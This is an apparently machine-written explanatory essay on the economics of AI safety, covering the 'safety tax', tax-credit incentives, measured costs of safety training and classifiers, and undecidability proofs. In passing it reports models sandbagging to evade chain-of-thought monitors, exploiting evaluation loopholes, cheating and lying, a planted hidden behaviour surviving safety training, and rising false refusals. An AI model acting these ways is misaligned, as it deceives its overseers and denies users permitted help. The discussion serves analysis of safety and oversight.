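# How much safety investment advanced AI would need, and whether governance can secure it

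## The claim that safety is a matter of paying for it

AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, involves both technical research and questions about how much developers spend on preventing harm and whether laws or rewards could make them spend more. Some researchers and legal scholars regard safety as a solvable but expensive problem, so that governments need only give developers enough incentive to pay for it. Others think that no amount of money would solve it, that competition leaves too little time, or that nobody will get the companies to pay. A tax credit for safety research makes sense if the only obstacle is expense, while people who think time is too short will want to slow or halt development.

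### What developers build and what could go wrong

A frontier developer is a company training AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Each model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (its weights) rather than on rules an engineer wrote. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, describes how developers make these models. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or sound through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors. In post-training, staff refine the model with worked examples and with feedback that rewards good outputs and penalises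 bad ones. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content, releases the product and monitors its use. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

People can misuse such a system for fraud, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because the developers' tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

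Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, which can happen without a malicious user. Alignment is the work of preventing this. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Misalignment or a deliberate instruction could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems then lacked the abilities this would require, though those abilities were improving.

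Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer spends, and the delay it accepts, to prevent harm from its AI systems. *Putting up Bumpers*, an Anthropic essay on aligning the first AI systems that have human-expert abilities, describes a procedure that requires this kind of investment. Researchers audit the model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. Some methods inspect its internal workings, and others try to provoke bad behaviour. If the researchers find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release, and if they find a serious warning sign, they look for the cause again. Audits and monitoring take staff time, retraining takes computing power, and every extra round postpones the release.

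### Why developers might need a reward

A developer would have good reason to bear these costs if it also bore the harm they prevent, but it would not bear the largest harms. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people other than the one who decides. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gave the example of driving to work. Other people suffer most of the harm from the pollution, and a petrol tax can correct the driver's incentive.

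With AI, the gap between private and public cost could be far wider. One estimate puts the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that no single AI firm could pay for a catastrophe on that scale. Victims would bear the rest. A firm therefore has no financial reason to keep adding precautions against losses larger than it could pay.

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that investment in making AI systems powerful is tens to hundreds of times greater than investment in making them safe. They propose to correct this with a tax credit that makes safety research profitable without making capability research (work that makes models more powerful) unprofitable. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) also proposes credits for customers who buy certified systems, priority in government purchasing,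 and public honours for safety research.

Arbel uses the seat belt as an everyday example. Ford offered belts as a $9 extra in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from them. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let its rivals use the design and became one of the most recognised car brands in the world. US law required seat belts in new cars from 1968. Ford's experience suggests that the market does not reliably reward safety, which is a reason for governments to do so.

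### The argument in five premises

In its strong form, the claim that governments can get safe AI by making safety spending pay needs all of the following:

1. A solution exists: some set of methods would make advanced AI acceptably safe.
2. Developers, with or without public money, can bear its cost.
3. Spending yields safety before dangerous systems arrive.
4. Governments can tie a reward to real safety and not to its appearance.
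5. The reward reaches every developer that matters.

The conclusion needs every premise to be true, so moderate doubt about each one can make the whole argument unlikely. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about 33%. The premises are not independent, since a more expensive solution will probably also be slower, so the figure is only an illustration.

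The most encouraging evidence that a solution exists comes from recent models. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes the company's main measure of alignment. One AI model is given a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model then grades the transcript. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on this measure between May and November 2025, and Leike credits fairly simple changes to training. But Leike also calls the measure very imperfect, and the improvement came while people could still read and understand what the models produced. Leike considers alignment unsolved for systems whose actions humans cannot follow.

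If no solution to alignment exists, rewards cannot produce one, though the money might still buy useful knowledge. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) calls for heavy government funding of alignment research but leaves open whether the problem is tractable. Fox argues that even if a concerted push failed, it would give policymakers an important fact to act on.

A solution might also exist but cost more than any developer will accept. Anthropic concedes that aligning a human-expert-level model could be "enormously slow and expensive", and that each correction could mean discarding much of a costly training run. A reward has to offset the safety tax, which is the extra cost, lost performance or delay of building a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. A credit that covers a tenth of that tax may pay for some more research, but the unsafe system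 remains more profitable.

A larger budget does not speed up every kind of research, so time is a separate constraint from money. In the slow and expensive case, Anthropic's procedure works only if competition and regulation allow developers as long as they need. The reward may also come late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that Congress can take several years to act, and expects AI to go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in that time. Safety methods that arrive after the first dangerous system can protect against later ones if the first does no irreversible damage.

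According to Arbel, the most serious objection to a research subsidy is that auditors may struggle to tell safety work from capability work. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, even when a developer has done nothing in particular for safety. Arbel replies that companies already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would not be worth the trouble or the damage to their reputation. That seems a fair answer to deliberate fraud, but it is weaker against relabelling, where a company claims the credit for work it would have done anyway. Even an honest developer can believe a model is safer than it is, since Bengio and colleagues find it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

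The reward has limited reach because one country's tax code does not bind developers in another. To address this, Arbel proposes a tax credit for customers who buy certified AI services. The credit would favour certified products wherever their makers are based, much as American tax advantages for energy-efficient goods led Korean appliance makers and Japanese car makers to redesign their products. This could influence companies that want American customers, but it would give no reason to change to developers that sell only elsewhere or governments that build models for their own use.

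Rewarding safety spending can lower risk even where it cannot ensure safety. Arbel defends the measures on this ground, and says they will not solve every safety problem. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, offers some support in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, where he describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". But the link between money and effort is not always straightforward. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023), a modelling paper, found that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but that subsidising one only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often do harm. A government would therefore need to know how much more safety-conscious a developer was than its rivals before subsidising it.

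### Three ways to deny the claim

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that the problem of controlling AI "is not solvable". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had distinguished between calling something impossible because a mathematical proof from stated axioms rules it out and calling it impossible because the speaker can see no way to do it. Yampolskiy aims to show that control is impossible in the first sense. He argues that researchers can make AI safer but never completely safe, and he accepts only complete safety where human survival is at stake.

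That standard is stricter than the one societies apply to nuclear reactors, which they run without a guarantee of zero risk. A proof that perfect safety is impossible would not show how close to it engineers can get. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science whose views Transformer also reports, thinks companies would have to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level people accept from reactors or asteroid strikes. That target is very hard to reach, but it is short of perfect safety, and Russell believes safe AI is possible.

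Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept that alignment may be achievable but argue that developers are not on track to solve it before someone builds superintelligence. Their 2026 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. As evidence, they cite easier problems that remain unsolved. Users can still craft inputs that get round a model's safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, potentially for decades, with a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

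Leike's results weaken the bleakest reading of this evidence, since they show that ordinary effort can fix some of those failures within months. Yet *Alignment is not solved* also raises the concern that once AI systems do more of the research, capabilities might improve so fast that little time remains for aligning superintelligence. Leike differs from Scher and colleagues on who will do the alignment work. Leike expects to build a model as good as human experts at alignment research, check it while people can still follow what it does, and then leave much of the remaining problem to it. If that succeeds, safety research can speed up as the danger grows. But extra spending on automated research could also multiply any subtle errors in the model's judgement that its makers miss.

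The remaining argument against the claim is that safety may be affordable, but nobody can be made to pay for it under present arrangements. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other researchers, gave the economic reason. Safety is expensive, and when it means a lower risk of human extinction it is a common good, so no company has a proper incentive to invest enough. The talk did not estimate the cost. Russell holds that safe AI is possible but that companies will not deliver it without regulation. He told NDTV that nearly all the leading AI chief executives admit to an enormous risk, and that several have said privately that they wish they could stop. This is Russell's account of private conversations, but Elon Musk has said something similar in public. In remarks quoted by Lawfare, Musk said that he had dragged his feet on AI, then decided that others would build it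 whatever he did, and joined the race.

Promises have not held up well under that pressure. OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its safety team and, by Arbel's account, gave the team 1% to 2%. Arbel takes this as a case for subsidies, which would change a research director's incentives each time they assign engineers or chips. He also argued in April 2026 that such rewards could pass in a political climate hostile to mandates, and that the practices they establish could later help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in a negligence suit. Until a court or legislature holds developers to those practices, a developer that values speed more than the credit can decline it.

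## What it costs to make a system safe

The size of the reward developers need depends on the size of the safety tax. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, called this an "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk and, according to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, credited the idea to Yudkowsky. The tax excludes work the developer would have done anyway to sell the product.

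If the alignment tax is zero, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one and costs no more, so nobody has a reason to build the unsafe one. *Alignment tax*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes the opposite extreme, where aligning a system destroys all its performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and none. Most people expect something in between. Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it, for example by making existing algorithms easier to align.

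### Research, running costs, lost performance and delay

A developer first pays for research to find a safety method that works. It then pays for the computing power that filters and monitors need each time someone uses the model. The model may also do worse at some tasks or refuse harmless requests. Testing and retraining delay the release.

Research is unusual among these costs because one payment can serve every developer. Once someone publishes a method, other developers can use it for little more than the cost of adapting it to their own models, much as other car makers could use Volvo's three-point seat belt. A government or charity could fund that research without asking any developer to give up an advantage.

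Running costs are harder to deal with. If a safeguard adds 20% to the computing bill, every developer that uses it pays the extra 20% each year, and a rival that leaves it out can keep charging less. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* examines whether subsidised computing power might offset some of this cost. A one-off payment for research can also sometimes remove most of a running cost.

### How the tax could change with capability

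*Safety tax functions*, an essay on LessWrong, treats the safety tax as a function of capability, because one percentage cannot describe the tax on a technology that keeps getting more powerful. The function gives the amount of safety investment that would be enough at each level of capability. The essay measures both capability and safety by the money or researcher-months spent on them so far, and the tax is the ratio of safety to capability. At a 10% tax, a developer spends $1 on safety for every $10 it spends on making the system more powerful.

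Some problems need solving only once. Engineers who send data over noisy lines use error-correcting codes, which slightly reduce efficiency but do not need reinventing as traffic grows. For problems like this, required spending levels off, so safety takes a smaller share of total spending as the technology advances. Computer security, however, requires more and more spending, because new infrastructure keeps creating weaknesses that defenders have to address.

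In the essay's typical case, the cost of making a technology safe peaks somewhere between its weak early stage and maturity. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only upkeep because researchers have already discovered how to make it safe. In between, developers have to pay for both upkeep and new safety research.

The invented figures below show why the shape matters. Each cell gives the total safety investment needed by the time a developer has spent a given amount on capability, with the tax in brackets.

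| Spent on capability so far | Problem solved once | Cost that rises steadily | Cost that peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.1 billion (10%) | $0.1 billion (10%) | $0.01 billion (1%) |
| $10 billion | $2 billion (20%) | $1 billion (10%) | $1 billion (10%) |
| $100 billion | $2 billion (2%) | $10 billion (10%) | $50 billion (50%) |
| $1,000 billion | $2 billion (0.2%) | $100 billion (10%) | $60 billion (6%) |

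A developer that always spends 10% as much on safety as on capability spends exactly enough if the cost of safety rises steadily. If the problem needs solving once, the developer is $1 billion short at the $10 billion stage and has more than enough later. If the cost peaks, the developer looks safe until it has spent $10 billion on capability, but by $100 billion it has put $10 billion into safety and needs $50 billion. By the last row it has spent $100 billion on safety, far more than the problem ever required, but it has run an unsafe system along the way. To avoid that, it would have had to spend another $49 billion on safety while its capability spending rose from $10 billion to $100 billion.

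The essay ranks the peak height of the safety tax as the most important influence on how hard it is to coordinate enough safety investment. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, while one that reaches 1,000 times capability spending would need very serious coordination. Coordination is also harder if the peak is sudden or long-lasting, or if the tax stays permanently high afterwards. The tax also depends on how much risk people will accept. For a well-understood problem, extra safety may need only some redundancy and cost little more. Nobody knows how hard the problem is for AI, so the spending that would almost certainly be enough could be far greater than the spending that would probably be enough.

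The essay expects the need for safety investment in AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. It argues that systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an irreversible catastrophe alone, because they would have to build an independent base of power while developers were watching for it. By the time much stronger systems arrive, researchers and their AI assistants may have worked out most of what alignment requires. In between, AI might speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability progress is easier to score automatically. This is a judgement about systems that do not exist yet, and the expectation that the need will fall after the peak assumes that the world gets through the dangerous period with enough time to learn from it.

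The model treats capability and safety as single quantities, but some safety work can begin only once systems of a certain capability exist. This matters for any plan to save up for the peak, because the developer in the example could put aside $40 billion early and still have no useful way to spend it until the danger had arrived.

### What safety training does to performance

Researchers have measured the tax mainly as lost performance in language models, and the results range from severe losses to gains. An early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a model that predicted text, and trained it on example answers and rankings from a team of 40 contractors. The trained model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension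 and translation from French. The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing some pre-training into the new stage, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. The training also improved performance on the requests that customers actually sent. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred those of a version with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3. This gain didn't show up on standard tests because they focus on tasks such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use.

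Customers want this kind of alignment because a model that follows instructions is more useful to them, so a developer would pay for the training even if it had no concern about safety. Most customers get no such benefit from a model that refuses dangerous requests, and the measured losses from training models to refuse have been larger.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much safety training reduces the performance of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Before safety training, their main model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. They then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Short, fixed refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the test average fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the underlying model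 had scored before it was trained to reason. Refusals that included long reasoning lowered the test average only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the tax in this experiment was lost performance. Better methods helped, but it isn't clear that a bigger training budget would have.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models lose ability when they train on safety examples written by another model in a style unlike their own. They had a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters reword the examples before training on them. Its average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on the original short refusals, but only to 48.7% after training on the reworded ones.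 Safety scores were slightly lower with rewording, at 96.3% instead of 99.5%. With another set of examples, the reasoning score after training was 42.3% with rewording and 21.1% without it, and rewording did not reduce safety.

In November 2026 Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came close to removing the loss in reasoning altogether. Each step of training moves a model's weights in some direction. Their method works out one direction that would improve safety, *s*, and one that would improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, so that the product *s·r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

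*s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r*

which removes the part of the safety step that works against reasoning. For small enough steps, what remains should leave reasoning unharmed. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3 and the average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge went from 73.4 to 73.8.

The method also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which those averages don't measure. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter version, these false refusals rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, even though Sun and colleagues had included training designed to prevent them. Without that training, the figure was 47.7%. The test uses harmless requests that look harmful, so an ordinary user would meet fewer refusals. But the researchers define the tax of making a model safe only as lost reasoning, so by their definition the tax on this model was close to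 zero.

Developers can also work on alignment during pre-training, by adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that average test performance was 2 to 4 percentage points lower with this method. The researchers could not afford to repeat pre-training enough times to measure how much results vary between runs, so some of that difference could be chance.

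Safety measures have often reduced the performance of larger models less than that of smaller ones. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found that written instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless could make small models perform worse but had little effect on larger ones. Canale (2026) reviews such results in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and reports that training with human feedback lowered the standard test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion.

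Newer commercial models also improve on safety and usefulness together, but this is limited evidence about the safety tax. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model answers harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra is also more capable in general, measuring the tax would require comparing it with an equally advanced version built without the safety work, which a developer has little reason to build.

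### What it costs to guard a model in use

The overhead of safeguards that run alongside a model is easier to measure. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful material, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the overhead of the first version, from 2025, and its 2026 successor. The first version cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing power and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

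While developing the successor, Anthropic tried a single-stage design that judged each answer together with the question that prompted it. This more than halved the number of successful attacks but increased the computing power needed by 50%. The final system therefore works in stages. The first check uses very little computing power. It reads signals that the model has already computed, and passes only suspicious exchanges to more computationally demanding classifiers. This reduced the computing overhead to about 1%, and in a month of real use the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final system needs a fortieth of the computing power of the single-stage design. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's.

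For a developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models, the difference between these overheads would be about $2.3 billion a year, so the research would pay for itself even if it had cost hundreds of millions. Other developers can now read how the system works and save much of the research cost, but each will still pay to run the system.

Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, presents a simple model of such choices in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In the model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, called its safety budget. People who want more safety can try to enlarge the budget, or can improve the technology so that the same budget achieves more. For a developer willing to accept a 24% overhead, the first classifiers would use almost the whole budget. The 2026 version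 would leave about 23 percentage points for other safeguards, though the developer might not use them for safety. The model assumes that the developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness given up. Redwood Research warns that this assumption fails when a developer is mainly trying to satisfy outsiders who have other priorities.

The same reasoning supports using expensive safeguards only where they matter most. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes reserving costly, specialised AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. If 1% of equally sized tasks cost ten times as much as usual, the total bill rises by 9%, compared with 900% if every task did. The saving depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, but a task that looks routine can turn out to be dangerous.

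Some developers still monitor much more widely. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost", though it gives no figure. Making a model easier to monitor can also take more computing power. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power this requires a "monitorability tax".

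### The price of a proof

Tests show how a system behaved in the cases tried, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible case. The best-known example of how much work such a proof takes is seL4, the kernel, or small core, of an operating system. It controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of code met their specification. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about 2 person-years, and the proof took about 20.

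Roughly 9 of those 20 person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, and the team expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take about 6. The safety tax was therefore around nine times the effort spent on the software itself for the first kernel, and would have been about three times for the second. After that, the proof places almost no burden on users because it does not slow the kernel down, although engineers have to update it when they change the code.

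As of 2026, AI systems can write long proofs that a computer then checks. Because the checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, AI is well suited to verification and should greatly reduce the labour of repeating a project like seL4. The saving is hard to estimate in person-years because AI helps more with writing a proof than with deciding what it should establish. People still have to get the specification right, since a correct proof of the wrong requirement doesn't make a system safe.

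Proving safety is much harder for a language model than for a kernel. Engineers can state exactly which program may read which part of memory, but nobody has an equally exact definition of misleading a user or helping a poisoner. A model's behaviour also comes from billions of weights that no engineer wrote. Some theorems limit what anyone can verify about arbitrary programs, however much they spend. Cheaper proofs are more immediately useful for the conventional software around a model, such as the barriers that keep it away from the internet. They could show that the model cannot cross a barrier under stated assumptions, but not that its advice will be honest.

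### Why stronger models could cost more

The encouraging results for larger models come from a narrow range of problems. Canale writes the effort needed to hold a particular risk at a fixed level as *aNᵏ*, where *N* is model size and *a* is a constant. The tax falls if the exponent *k* is below 1, because effort then grows more slowly than the model, and rises if *k* is above 1.

In data on text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, the computing power needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew in proportion to model size raised to the power of about 0.60. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much. As a share of the computing power used in pre-training, this fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

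Canale also ran a pilot on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Correcting false answers took about the same effort at every size, while the effort to correct risky attitudes grew with an exponent of 0.48. In both cases, the growth was steeper among the largest models. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, the estimated exponent was 0.89, but this was too uncertain to classify. Canale also hid a harmful behaviour in the models. Training that targeted its known trigger removed it quickly, but general safety training that didn't use this knowledge failed to remove it at four of the five sizes tested.

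Even accurate measurements of small models can mislead when the effort needed to address different risks grows at different rates. Suppose one problem takes 100 units of effort in a small model, growing with the square root of model size, while another takes 1 unit, growing with model size to the power of 1.2. At first the second problem is about 1% of the total effort and hardly affects the trend. In a model a thousand times larger, it is more than half, and its share keeps growing. Canale proves in general that when the total is a sum of such curves, a fit to small models underestimates how fast the total grows in large ones. The pilot does not establish which pattern holds for frontier models.

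Most of these experiments also count failures that people or existing software can recognise, such as a harmful answer. A stronger model might fail in ways that its evaluators miss, and its developer would need better evaluators as well as better training. Astra shows early signs of this. OpenAI found it better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But Astra was also better at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade those monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI says it now needs ways to audit alignment that do not rely on written reasoning, and developing and running them will add to the tax on its next models.

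## Proofs that AI safety cannot be guaranteed

Most of the mathematical proofs that seem to show advanced AI can never be made safe establish something narrower. Some show that no single test can sort every possible program into safe and unsafe. Others show that testing cannot give complete certainty. A third group shows that the work needed for a complete check can grow very fast as systems become more capable, which bears on the size of the safety tax but leaves open whether safe AI is possible.

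### Why no test works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a procedure, *H*, existed. A programmer could then write a program, *Q*, that reads any program's code and uses *H* to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. *Q* runs for ever if *H* predicts that the program stops, and stops if *H* predicts that it runs for ever. When *Q* reads its own code, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts, so *H* gets at least one case wrong.

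In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the letter X. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which can be checked by counting characters.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm:

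1. Suppose a checker always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program, running on any given input, will harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where *T* cannot hurt anyone, and then does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful act only if *T* stops, so it does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
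4. The checker's verdict on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* halts. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, but it only rules out a checker that covers every program, always reaches a verdict and never makes a mistake. A checker can still keep out harmful programs by rejecting any program it cannot classify. The crudest version rejects everything, while a more useful one passes programs that follow rules known to be safe and rejects the rest. But a checker that always reaches a verdict and never passes a harmful program must reject some harmless ones. For a developer, this lost performance is part of the safety tax, and the theorem does not show how large the loss is. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on gatekeepers for AI agents, presents a related result, but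 a gatekeeper that fails to certify some safe programs can still keep out all the dangerous ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They define containment as stopping the machine when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise, so a strategy that also blocks some harmless actions does not count. On those terms, containment requires a single procedure that predicts harm in every case, which is impossible. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond this result, because people control many things whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

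Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied the month after the paper appeared. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the result with a well-known limit in mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. Likewise, engineers need to understand only the particular program they are about to run, and they can write it so that it is easier to check. CSER adds that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose the calculations that serve their purposes.

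The reply is right about what the theorem proves. However, current AI agents write and run their own code, which brings them closer to the theorem's assumption of a machine that can run any program. A developer can limit what code an agent runs and for how long, but this makes the agent somewhat less useful. CSER also accepts that, in practice, complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees.

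The "busy beaver" problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, has no general solution but can still be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When their paper appeared, mathematicians had settled only sizes below five, and the leading candidate at size five ran for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that this candidate was the busy beaver. Each larger size may need new ideas and far more work. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson showed in 2016 that the usual axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC set theory, cannot settle the problem for programs with 7,910 internal states, and later work lowered that figure to about 745. Because even a particular case can be unanswerable, developers have a reason to choose designs that are easy to check.

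### Designing a system so that it can be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no verifier works for every possible AI system. In their version of the proof, a model contains a copy of the verifier's code. The model runs the verifier on itself, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned". They conclude that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary models and instead build models from parts with proven properties.

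Their main proposal is to use only systems that always halt. A basic neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, for each input. If the input has *L* bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so a computer could in principle determine whether the network is aligned by running it on each one and judging the output. But a message of only 34 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 10⁸² possible versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

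Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the system produces it. A program they call a judge tests the output and replaces it with a harmless default if it fails. This guarantees that every output leaving the system passes the judge's test, whatever the network does, without anyone having to test all possible inputs. The guarantee makes the system safe only if the judge correctly identifies harmful outputs, and Melo and colleagues say that writing such a program is the main practical difficulty. Anthropic's classifiers do a similar job, but they were trained on examples and have no such guarantee.

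Agents create a further problem because they feed the results of one step into the next, and this loop may never halt even if each step does. A counter can solve this by forcing the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest a penalty for running time that eventually outweighs any reward. The counter is the stronger measure because the penalty works only if the system pursues the goal its designers gave it, which is what they are trying to establish.

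A system that halts can still do harm before it stops, and outputs that each look acceptable can add up to a harmful plan. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint does not solve alignment. But it removes the obstacle that Rice's theorem seemed to create, because a developer can choose a design for which the question has a computable answer. It is still difficult to find that answer and to define harm.

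### A flawed proof about guardrails

Vassilev (2025), of the US standards agency NIST, claims to show in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no set of guardrails can stop users from extracting forbidden material. The proof is based on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and concerns statements of the form "every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt.

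Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text, so most of them are not the output of any program this short. Suppose a reliable checker could prove this for some prompt. A short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a proof, and then output the prompt. Apart from a fixed amount of code, the program needs to store only *n*, and even an *n* of one million takes just 20 bits. For large *n*, a program much shorter than *n* bits would therefore output a prompt that the checker had proved no program of *n* bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so no reliable checker can prove this for any prompt once *n* is large enough.

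That much is sound, but the unprovable statement is about how briefly a program can describe a prompt, whereas a guardrail only has to determine whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. This does not follow, because the prompts in the proof are, by the paper's own definition, ones the policy already blocks. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, and so is one that accepts only a short list of approved questions.

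Vassilev also gives a version for systems that accept prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, short programs can produce every forbidden prompt, so the statement is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as confirmation of the theorem. The paper's practical advice, to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules, is sensible regardless of Gödel's theorem, because experiments show that attackers keep finding ways round guardrails.

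### Why testing and training fall short of certainty

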